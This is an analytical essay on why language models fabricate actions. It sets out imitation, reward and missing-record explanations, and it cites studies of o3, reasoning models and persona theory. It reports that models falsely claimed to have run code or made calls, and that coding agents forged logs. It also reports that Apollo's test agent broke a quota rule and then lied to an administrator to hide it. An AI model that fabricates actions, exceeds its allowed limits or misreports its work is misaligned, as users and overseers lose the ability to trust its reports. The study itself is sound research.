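# Do language models fabricate actions because they imitate human text?

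## What o3 claimed to have done, and how such models are trained

A language model fabricates an action when it claims to have done something it did not do, such as running code, opening a web page or making a phone call. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants like ChatGPT, write text a small piece at a time, and some can also operate other software. In April 2025, outside testers recorded o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, telling a user that it had timed some code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". The model had no tool for running code in that conversation, and it had no laptop.

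After OpenAI released o3, users reported similar claims. One said that o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to check details about a café. When another asked for the sources behind a statistic on scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations, among other things. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production, but newer systems still make such claims. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI programming assistants, counts 86 incidents in which an assistant claimed to have taken an action or investigated a problem without evidence that it had. In one of them, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. A further 53 incidents involve forged evidence, such as terminal logs. One agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere.

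Researchers disagree about why models do this, and much of the disagreement is about which part of a model's training, or of how it runs afterwards, is responsible.

### From predicting text to using tools

The first stage is pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text, most of it written by people, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, training lowers the sum over all positions t of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the data for o1, o3's predecessor, included both publicly available and proprietary material. A model that has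 had only this training is called a base model, and if someone types in the first half of a recipe, it writes the second half.

Base models make poor assistants because they may follow a question with more questions like it. So the developer trains the model further on conversations. People write examples of good replies, and people or other models rate the replies that the model produces. The training then makes the better-rated kinds of reply more probable. The result is a chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It still continues a document, but the document is now a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines.

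Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 go through another large stage of training. The system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI's public report on their safety tests, describes "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" (OpenAI, 2025). A chain of thought is the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. Developers often hide this text and show the user a summary. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable.

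In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends on the result, regardless of the steps that led to it. A program may check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its tests. In the simplest version, training raises the probability of every token in an attempt that scored above average, including remarks that did not contribute to the result. OpenAI says its models learn in this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The company's account of the training does not specify which results earned a reward, so outsiders who want to attribute a behaviour to the rewards have to infer what they were.

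Chat models are usually trained with some reinforcement learning too, using human ratings as the reward. Reasoning models are distinguished by large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning, much of it on tasks with checkable results.

The released o3 also had tools. OpenAI lists web browsing, the programming language Python, file analysis and several others, which the model could use in the middle of its chain of thought, for instance to crop an image or run Python on some data. A language model produces only text, so it cannot run anything by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Outside software recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result, called the observation, to the conversation.

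The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the cycle in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The model writes a message, and if it includes a tool call, the next message contains the tool's output. The software then gives the model the earlier messages, but not its earlier reasoning, and the model writes again. If a message contains no tool call, the Institute's software inserts a line asking the model to continue. The cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

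Suppose a user asks how long a function takes to run. A model with a Python tool can write a call that times the function, let the software run it, and report the "1.8 seconds" that appears in the observation. A model without the tool can still write "I ran it, and it took 1.8 seconds", because writing that sentence doesn't require a tool. The two answers may be identical, so someone has to check the record for the observation to tell them apart, and the user of a chat assistant often sees only the answer.

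Sometimes the software running the model contributes to the problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a test of 13 models in which each model was supposed to write an action and then wait for the observation. But the software did not stop the model after the action, and it accepted any final answer it found and ended the run. Among the wrong runs by proprietary models, 469 contained no executed tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written the action and the final answer together, so the run ended before the action could be executed, and the answer gave the result the model had predicted.

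The share of wrong runs with fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A different interface could change a model's behaviour a lot. Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this set-up and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format. A fabrication rate measured in one set-up may therefore not hold for the same model with different software around it.

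### The Transluce study

The MacBook claim comes from a study by Chowdhury, Johnson, Huang, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, written for Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. The study was published on 16 April 2025, the same day as OpenAI's system card for o3. *Welcome to Docent*, the guide to one of Transluce's tools, lists the study as an investigation of o3's "tendency to hallucinate fabricated actions".

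The authors tested a pre-release version of o3 without a coding tool. Human and automated testers generated more than a thousand conversations, and the authors looked for odd behaviour in them using Docent, a program that summarises, groups and searches transcripts. Reading everything by hand is seldom practical with current systems because a single AI agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*.

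Transluce found that o3 frequently claimed actions it had never taken, and justified those claims elaborately when the user objected. In one dialogue about a prime number, it did this over several turns. In 71 transcripts o3 claimed to have run code on an external laptop, and in some of these it added that it had copied the numbers into its answer. The MacBook claim was therefore not a one-off, but we can't tell from this count how often an ordinary user would see such a claim, because many of the conversations were deliberate attempts to elicit one.

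To compare models, the researchers automated those attempts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as an "investigator agent" that played the user and tried to lead the model under test into a false claim about its actions. For each model they ran 400 zero-shot conversations, in which the investigator had only instructions, and 500 few-shot conversations (2,000 for o3), in which it also had examples to follow. A grader scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how clearly the behaviour appeared, and a score of 4 or above counted as a success for the investigator. A high success rate therefore means that the model under test was easy to lead into a fabrication.

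The study compared three reasoning models (o3, o1 and o3-mini) with two chat models from OpenAI's GPT series. Both o1 and o3-mini also misrepresented what they could do, so the problem was not limited to o3 or to something unfinished in its pre-release version. The reasoning models made these false claims more often than the chat models did, which is the main reason the study is cited in arguments about reinforcement learning.

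The authors warn that their scores cover a narrow range of possible prompts and do not rank reasoning models against other models in general. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern than chance. With 500 independent conversations, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 2.2 percentage points, and with 2,000 it is about 1.1. But an investigator that keeps pressing a model with one kind of question measures how the model responds to that kind, and a model that does badly on it may do well on another. The test also took away the Python tool that o3 would normally have had in ChatGPT, so the results are little evidence of how often the complete product invented a calculation that it could have run.

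Later work suggests that the behaviour is far from universal. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) re-examines an existing benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench. One version of the benchmark instructs the model to execute Python, but the researchers found that no code had run. The model had claimed to do the calculation but had only picked an option letter. The researchers then checked what models executed, across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting and two further models adapted to climate science.

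They found fabricated execution in only ten records. Eight came from the two ClimateGPT models, which have 70 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, one with reasoning switched on and one with it off. The larger models produced none, although the researchers also saw a milder fault, in which a model claimed to use one method but its calculation followed another. These findings don't contradict Transluce's result, because calculations in environmental science put much less pressure on a model than an investigator trying to draw out a false claim. But they are evidence against the view that fabricated actions are bound to become more common as models grow more capable.

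### Error, confabulation and lie

People have called o3's claims hallucinations, lies and much else, often within the same discussion. The words imply different things about what went wrong.

A factual error is a false statement about the world that comes from wrong or missing information. Developers use sets of questions to measure how often models make such errors. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reports that o3 had a higher hallucination rate than o1 (33% against 16%) but also higher accuracy (59% against 47%). OpenAI says this is because o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more of them right and more of them wrong, though it says the cause needs more research. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts of all kinds, the hallucination rates were closer, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. These figures show that o3 readily makes claims, but they don't measure fabricated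 actions, which are false statements about what the model itself has done.

Confabulation is a term from the study of memory disorders. A patient who cannot remember the morning may, in good faith, give a plausible but false account of it. Applied to a language model, the term means a plausible false account that fills a gap in its knowledge or memory, without intent to deceive. Whether a model can act in good faith is a hard question, but the definition requires only that it not be trying to deceive.

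To lie, a speaker must also believe the statement is false and make it anyway, normally so that the listener will believe it. Researchers at Anthropic use a similar idea when they test methods for making models honest, looking for statements that the model itself believes to be false. The clearest candidate for a lie in OpenAI's system card comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave an agent 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to alter the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for the job's success. This false answer concealed the forbidden change. Apollo had supplied the goal and strongly nudged the model to pursue it, so the test shows what the model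 can do under such pressure, but is weaker evidence of what it does unprompted.

The MacBook claim is harder to classify. It could be a confabulation or a lie, but not an ordinary factual error, because no missing fact about the world would explain it. Which one it is depends on what was happening inside the model when it wrote the claim, and outside observers have trouble finding that out. Anthropic's later work on lie detectors cites an argument by Smith and colleagues that strategic deception remains fundamentally difficult to distinguish from reflexive responses. Some think the chain of thought reveals the answer. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to carry out a long calculation step by step and read intent directly in its reasoning.

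AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* avoids the word "lies" for the false emails its AI agents wrote, on the grounds that nobody knows what the agents truly intended. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where AI agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access. Over two weeks, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or inventions, and most went to addresses the agents had made up.

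A definition can also leave out intent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tests whether a user who read only the assistant's prose would form a false picture when the assistant had an accurate one in its logs, tool outputs or reasoning. An assistant fails this test if it reports success it could not verify, leaves errors out of its summary, or claims work it did not complete. The term "fabricated action" is also neutral about intent, because it describes a mismatch between a claim and a record of events, both of which can be inspected. By contrast, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* classifies its 86 unsupported claims as "Deception", although its definition requires only a claim without evidence of the action, so a reader who sees only the label will think the paper established a motive.

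### Three explanations and what hangs on them

The inheritance explanation is that models fabricate actions because they learned in pretraining to imitate people, and people who answer technical questions often describe the work they did. The reward explanation is that later training produces or strengthens the false claims, because answers presented as checked and executed tend to score well. The missing-record explanation starts with the software, which discards the model's reasoning from earlier turns. If a user then asks how the model reached an answer, that reasoning is no longer available to the model.

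The three explanations can all be true. A model could pick up the habit from human text, keep it because nothing in training penalised it, and show it most plainly when it can no longer see its earlier reasoning. But the explanations predict different things. If imitation is the main cause, base models and ordinary chat models should fabricate actions too. If reward is the main cause, fabrication should increase with the amount of reinforcement learning, at least where the scoring cannot detect it. If the main cause is the loss of earlier reasoning, a model that can still see that reasoning should describe its actions more accurately.

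The choice between them matters well beyond o3. Within days of the model's release, commentators were calling it a liar and treating its inventions as an early case of what AI safety researchers had long predicted, that training by reward would produce systems that deceive people in pursuit of their goals. If they are right, o3's story about a MacBook is a small example of a dangerous tendency, and we should expect more capable models to deceive more skillfully and about more important things.

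The reading requires both that reinforcement learning produced the fabrications and that they are deception, which means the model believed they were false and made them for some purpose. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because reward can strengthen a reflex as well as a strategy. Apollo's case of the computing credits does not depend on this question, since the agent broke a rule and then denied it, but the MacBook claim does. If o3 was continuing a familiar kind of human anecdote, or guessing at a past it could no longer see, its false report is a serious defect in a tool that people rely on but weak evidence about the model's goals.

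## The view that models imitate how people describe their work

When someone on a programming forum writes that a function takes 1.8 seconds and another user asks how they got that number, the answer usually describes how they measured it, including the machine, the Python version and perhaps the number of runs they averaged. Hardly anyone replies that they made the number up, because people who haven't timed a function don't usually post timings. A model that has learned to predict this kind of writing will therefore answer the question with a machine, a version and a procedure, whether or not any code ran. According to the inheritance explanation, this is why o3 mentioned a MacBook Pro.

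### Why pretraining makes the claim likely

A person who measures something for a forum post runs the code and reads the result off a screen, but the post contains only their report. Pretraining data therefore includes claims of past action that directly follow a question, with no record of the action before them. The model lowers its prediction error by learning to predict such claims there, and most of the people who wrote them had done what they described. These predictions produce false reports only when the model writes the answer itself without having taken the action.

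Most writing about work reports an action without including a record of it. A reviewer says she used a vacuum cleaner for a month, and a traveller says he rang the hotel to check the price. Records of tool use are an exception, because the tool call and the observation appear before the report. A model trained on many of these records could learn that the report depends on the observation, but little in ordinary prose would teach it this.

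On this view, imitation goes wrong specifically in sentences whose truth depends on an event outside the text. A good enough imitation of a mathematical proof is a proof, and a reader can check it on the page. But a model can imitate a timing report perfectly without having timed anything, and getting better at prediction will only make its report more convincing. More pretraining on the same kind of text therefore shouldn't stop models from fabricating such reports.

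Later training on conversations can suppress fabricated actions, because examples in which the assistant admits that it can't run code make such admissions more likely. But models can make many kinds of false claim, from timing code to visiting a shop, and the model may still imitate what people say when the examples don't cover a particular kind. Some examples may even teach the model to fabricate actions. The people who write example replies can look things up before they answer, so one of them might truthfully write "I checked the documentation", and a model trained on that reply may learn to say the same when it hasn't checked anything.

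### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks a model without tools how fast some code runs. The model's prediction of the assistant's reply mixes two possible speakers, a human-like one who has a computer and an AI without tools. The conversation so far gives the human-like speaker a weight of 5%. That speaker would write "I measured 12.4 ms" with probability 0.5, and the AI without tools would write it with probability 0.01. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance that the model writes the sentence is then

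0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345,

or about 3.5%. In a thousand such conversations the sentence would appear about 35 times, and in 25 of those it would come from the human-like speaker.

Now suppose the model has written it. The sentence becomes part of the conversation that the model reads when it predicts what comes next, and it is evidence about who is speaking. Bayes' rule gives the new weight on the human-like speaker as

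(0.05 × 0.5) / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72.

One sentence has raised the weight from 5% to about 72%. The chance that the next reply contains another claim of the same kind is now a little over 36%, more than ten times the initial chance. If it does, the weight rises above 99%.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the model's first sentence is "I can't run code here", which the AI without tools would write with probability 0.5 and the human-like speaker with probability 0.01. The weight on the human-like speaker falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of a false measurement in the next reply falls to about 1%. The same model, asked the same question, can therefore be honest throughout one conversation and describe benchmarks it never ran in another, depending on how its first reply happens to begin.

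The user's question can also make the model more likely to answer as a human would, even before the model has written anything. "What machine did you run it on?", for example, presupposes a machine. The imitation view also fits the elaborate defences that Transluce saw from o3, since a person who really had run the code would respond to doubt with more detail about the laptop.

The calculation describes an ideal predictor that assigns explicit probabilities to two speakers. A trained network at best approximates this, so only the direction of the changes carries over to real models. The calculation also assumes the initial 5%, but the weight a model initially gives a human-like speaker depends on its later training. It can therefore explain why a fabrication grows once it has begun, but not why o3 starts fabricating more often than GPT-4o.

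### The weekend that took 36 seconds

In *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (April 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' complaints about o3, including the phone calls to the café and the citations of private chats. He took them as evidence of misalignment, meaning that the model's behaviour differed from what its developer wanted. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks, replied that some of the examples did look like lies, but that others looked like "base-model-style improv".

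In the commenter's own examples, o3 claimed to have spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" on reading that had taken 36 seconds. The claims were too obviously false to deceive anyone, and a model as capable as o3 could presumably have worked that out. They also gained the model nothing, since a user would much rather wait 36 seconds than a weekend. But a person who read the same documents could have said the same thing in good faith, and an actor improvising a character from a short description fills in details the same way.

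The commenter conceded that the laptop and the phone calls are less clear. If a user believed that o3 had timed the code or rung the café, the answer would seem more reliable, which could conceivably benefit the model. But nobody would believe such claims, and Mowshowitz himself remarked on how implausible the lies were.

The lack of any gain is good evidence against a deliberate attempt to fool this user. It is weaker evidence against the reward explanation, because the sentence may have helped in training, with a less sceptical grader, and become a habit. Another commenter made a similar argument, that a model exploiting graded rubrics would also produce the weekend claims. The claims' implausibility is also limited evidence, because a model can be bad at judging what people will believe.

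The resemblance to what a human would say is harder to explain if training taught o3 to claim whatever makes an answer look verified. In that case, the most credible claim for an AI would be that it ran the code in its own Python tool, which the released o3 normally has. Claiming to have used a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" is less credible, and makes sense only as the kind of thing a programmer says. Reward could still have made o3 more likely to claim some sort of measurement, but the details of the claim seem to come from human text.

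The commenter also guessed, based only on using the product, why o3 in particular behaved like this. Perhaps OpenAI gave it less of the training that makes assistants helpful, harmless and honest, or perhaps much more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks disrupted the effects of the usual amount of that training. The commenter called the model "undercooked" and pointed to other oddities, such as nonstandard typographic characters, far too many tables and a manic, promotional tone. The commenter suggested that such a model may also be unsure what it is and whom it is talking to. It might then be confused about whether it is human, which would explain why it says these things so openly.

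Another reply under the post explained why such confusion is easy. Before anyone had built a chat model, no body of text showed how an AI assistant behaves. Telling the model that the assistant was a language model therefore settled very little about how it should act, and the model had to fill in the rest from what it knew about people. The assistant already writes emails, expresses sympathy and has opinions on ethics, as people do, so it may also mention spending a weekend on research unless someone trains it not to.

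The same reply cited an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on documents from a fictional world where AI systems have a particular set of biases. They then trained the model to show some of those biases, and it began to show the others too, without any reinforcement. Lindsey and colleagues later found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity in the network, that represented the biases. When they formatted 100 short prompts as dialogues with an assistant, the feature was active in all of them. Without that formatting, it was active in only one. The model had apparently associated all the biases with the assistant's character, so training it to show some of them led it to show the rest.

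### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since turned this way of thinking into a general theory. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, which they call personas. They credit the idea to earlier work, listing versions of it going back to 2022.

The argument for this view starts from what it takes to predict a story. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. To do that well, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants. Predicting a forum discussion well likewise depends on who is posting and why. Training on a large body of text therefore teaches a model to simulate many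 people, as well as fictional characters and robots.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer puts the user's request into a document laid out as a dialogue. An early version of this method began the document with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. According to Marks and colleagues, this basic picture still holds after later training, which adjusts the model's idea of what the assistant is like, for example by making the character more knowledgeable or polite, and the character's traits then largely determine what users see.

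Anthropic has described the same step as choosing one character from an enormous cast, and concedes that associations in the training data shape the character's personality in ways the company doesn't directly control. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the theory for general readers, goes further, saying that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. If that is right, we need to explain why most assistants usually don't talk about having a laptop, rather than look for a special cause when one does.

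The best support for the theory comes from experiments in which training on one narrow behaviour changed others that seem unrelated to it. Models trained to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for also produced text expressing a wish to harm people. Models trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues argue that the model infers what sort of person would write such things. A programmer who quietly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names is more likely to be living in the 1800s. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user openly requested insecure code, the broader bad behaviour did not appear. The model had learned to write nearly the same code, but writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

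This suggests that reward and inheritance could work together. A training programme might reward answers that read like an experienced engineer's, but never reward a false claim about running code. The model might still become more inclined to simulate an experienced engineer, including the habit of timing code on a laptop. Fabrications would then increase with training, even though no grader had ever favoured one. Nobody has shown that this happened to o3, but the bird names and the fictional biases show that training a model on one trait can also bring out related ones. If that happened here, it would be much harder to distinguish the two explanations using fabrication rates alone.

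Evidence from inside the networks also supports this view. One group of researchers found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much it is behaving as an AI assistant. The assistant is at one end of the axis, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the other end, models seemed to stop identifying as AIs. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, so later training did not create it. Another group found directions for personality traits, including a "propensity to hallucinate", and could strengthen or weaken these traits by changing the activity along them. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of research may make the theory look stronger than it is, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training builds from scratch.

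A fair objection to much of this evidence is that the theory explains results after the fact and might have explained the opposite results equally well. If the models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Supporters usually reply that the training examples didn't look careless, because they inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and that the relevant comparison is with the original model, which behaved maliciously less often. The opposite result would have been harder to explain for the bird names, because archaic names are obviously more typical of the nineteenth century than of the present. Even so, the theory would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict such a result in advance.

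### The MacBook and the navy blue blazer

Marks and colleagues count o3's laptop among the evidence for their theory. They point to Transluce's transcripts, where o3 explained a wrong answer by claiming to have miscopied a number by hand, missing part of it because the number had wrapped onto a second line. The excuse makes o3 look clumsy, and it describes a mistake that people make at a keyboard but that a program passing text from one place to another doesn't.

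Their other striking case involves a Claude model that Anthropic had put in charge of a small vending-machine business. The model told a customer that it would deliver products "in person" and that it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". The customers were Anthropic employees, according to the company, so they were especially unlikely to believe it.

In the blazer incident, Claude made a promise about the future and gave a false description of itself, which is not strictly a fabricated action like o3's claim to have done something in the past. The incident is still relevant because it is hard to see what reward could have encouraged it. A grader might prefer a calculation that someone has supposedly checked, but it is hard to imagine a task that rewards a shop assistant for saying it is wearing a tie. However, a shopkeeper who offers to deliver goods and says how to recognise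 him is an ordinary figure in human writing. The incident shows that an assistant can slip into describing a human body and human plans with no obvious benefit, and a model that does this can presumably describe a human past too.

Milder versions are common. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Assistants also describe themselves as chuckling at a joke or taking another look at some code. Most readers take these phrases as figures of speech, which is partly why they persist. "Taking another look" is perhaps a borderline case of a fabricated action, because it can be a figure of speech or a claim to have rechecked something, and the user may rely on it as a claim.

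The anecdotes don't show how often models fabricate actions. Claude presumably had many exchanges while running the shop in which it didn't mention its clothes, but we don't know how many. The anecdotes also don't separate the possible causes. The claims o3 made are consistent with the theory that assistants draw on human characters, but also with the theory that reinforcement learning trained o3 to appear thorough and human text supplied the details. I would give the anecdotes more weight as evidence about what models fabricate than about how often they do it.

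### How much of a model's behaviour personas explain

Assistants also make mistakes that no person would make. They have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues acknowledge these cases and attribute them to the model's limited ability to simulate a competent character. That may well be correct, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any false claim will fit if human-like errors are attributed to the persona and strange errors to a faulty simulation of it.

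Their larger doubt is whether personas fully explain how models behave. On one view, the network, which they compare to an operating system, only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and uses the assistant character as a mask. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which later training builds a simple mechanism that switches between personas according to what has worked.

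That possibility affects whether a fabrication counts as a lie. In their example, a developer trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows about the Games and lies. Or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who sincerely denies knowing about them. The user gets the same false impression either way, but with Bob no character is lying. A model could similarly switch to a speaker with a laptop whenever a user asks for a timing. The speaker's account would be sincere within the fiction, and the fault would be in the switching, which training might have encouraged.

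Some results count against the strictest form of the theory, in which a trained model still only predicts text. In one test, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the assistant would get a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words, not the assistant's. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so later training had added a preference that appeared outside the assistant's lines. The researchers think this could still be the assistant's character affecting other text, and they don't regard the result as decisive.

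The theory is most open to doubt when models are trained by reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so training by reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training will give models more opportunity to develop such behaviour. Their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers increased that training substantially. But nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026), finds that assistants' characters feel less coherent as the models become more capable. If so, it may become less useful to ask what a new system's character would say.

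Training text now also includes much writing by and about AI assistants, so newer models can imitate assistants in addition to people. This could reduce fabrication if the text shows assistants admitting what they can't do. But many recent assistants run code, and their transcripts contain true reports of having run it. A model without tools that imitates one of these assistants will falsely claim to have run code, and the claim will sound natural for an AI. In the worked example, this would raise the 0.01 for the AI speaker, and the absence of MacBooks and blazers would no longer mean that imitation had stopped.

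### What the view predicts

If fabricated actions come from pretraining, base models and chat models should produce them too, at least when the conversation invites them. Some of these fabrications should make an answer look better, but others should be useless or make the model look bad, like the weekend of reading and the miscopied number. As the worked example suggests, an invented measurement in the assistant's first reply should make further inventions much more likely, while an honest "I can't run code here" in that reply should make them rarer.

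A more direct test would change the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. A similar experiment could pretrain two models, adding documents about assistants that have no tools and say so to the data for only one, and then give both the same later training. If the model with the extra documents invented fewer actions, imitation would be a cause of the fabrication and not just a source of its details.

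The view would be much less plausible if base models and chat models rarely fabricated actions when asked the same questions that lead reasoning models to do so. Transluce's comparison is weaker evidence against it, because o3 and the GPT models all learned from human text, yet the reasoning models fabricated more. A supporter can answer that reinforcement learning weakened the training that had suppressed the habit. In that case, human-like claims that serve no purpose should increase along with the useful ones. If reinforcement learning increased only the claims that could earn a better score, and those claims disappeared whenever the grader could check them, imitation would explain little beyond which laptop a model claims to have used.

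## The view that training rewards produce the fabrications

Imitation alone doesn't explain why o3 fabricated actions more often than GPT-4o. The most obvious difference between the two models is o3's large-scale reinforcement learning. Rewards could have made fabricated actions more common in several ways, some of which don't require the false claim itself to be rewarded.

### When guessing pays

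Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. That is more than 0 when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

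Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep making things up after pretraining. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit at all for "I don't know", while the tenth may rate it below an answer that contains inventions. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is the formula above turned round. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

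Benchmarks measure finished models, so this isn't direct evidence about training. But developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and outcome-based reinforcement learning creates the same incentive to guess if it gives an admission of ignorance the same score as a wrong answer. A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because a model whose search fails still loses nothing by guessing.

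Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model has so many wrong answers to offer in the first place. They prove that base models should make some kinds of false statement even if their training text contains none. The proof turns writing into a true-or-false test. Take an equal mixture of valid answers and random plausible errors, and count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. A model that sorts this mixture badly must also produce errors when it writes:

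error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

V is the largest number of valid answers any question has, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers any question has. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the mixture and δ is negligible, at least 19% of its answers will be wrong.

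Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn them one at a time. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Pretraining would lead to falsehoods in this way even if the training text contained no anecdotes about people's own work. But this doesn't directly explain fabricated actions. Kalai and colleagues judge an error by the prompt and the response alone, and set aside cases that depend on anything else, such as whether someone on a forum really timed a function. Similarly, the guessing threshold explains why a model would offer "1.8 seconds" but not why it would add that it ran the code.

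### How a false claim can spread without earning anything

The false claim can still become more common because it comes attached to guesses. Suppose a model without tools makes 100 attempts at predicting what a program prints, and a checker compares only the predicted output with the real one. In 40 attempts the model says that it can't run the program. In 30 it gives a bare guess, and in the other 30 it says that it ran the program and reports a result. One guess in ten is right, with or without the claim. (These numbers are invented.)

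The model then earns 6 points in 100 attempts, an average of 0.06. An admission scores 0, which is below that average, and a guess scores 0.10 on average, which is above it. Training will therefore make both kinds of guess more common and admissions rarer. If this continues until the admissions have disappeared, the model will claim to have run the program in 50% of attempts instead of 30%, even though guesses with that claim score no higher on average than guesses without it.

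Giving 0.2 points for an admission would reverse the effect of training. The average score would rise to 0.14, guesses would score below it, and training would make both the guesses and the false claims rarer. On this account, a developer could reduce fabricated actions without detecting any, by rewarding models enough for saying that they don't know.

### Pretending to run Python

Transluce suggests that pretending to use a code tool may also help a reasoning model organise its work and get the right answer. Writing a program makes the model name each quantity and put the steps in order, and "running" it makes the model write down results that it can use later. If attempts with this pretence succeed more often, training that scores only the final answer will reinforce it without penalising it.

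In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in a small open mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They gave it a standard set of 500 problems and no means of running code. It wrote Python in 65% of its answers, and it could also make up the program's output. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, followed it with the output "10.816653826391969", and correctly concluded that the answer was 3√13. The invented output is correct to fourteen decimal places.

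The model got 60.9% of the problems right when it wrote Python and 28% when it used only words. The 28% comes from the paper's introduction. A table gives 35%, but that figure doesn't fit the overall accuracy of 49.4%. The gap could arise because the model writes code for easier problems, so the researchers made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its overall accuracy rose to 64.4%, which shows that the pretence of using Python helped.

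They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, and most of the reward schemes they tried raised the share of answers with Python to around 90% within 15 steps. But when they rewarded correct answers, the share later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. The habit also shrank in models that it didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, wrote Python in 92.2% of its answers at first, but was right less often with it (39.9%) than without it (61.5%), and rewarding correct answers made it use Python less. So on this view, training should increase the pretence only while it improves the score.

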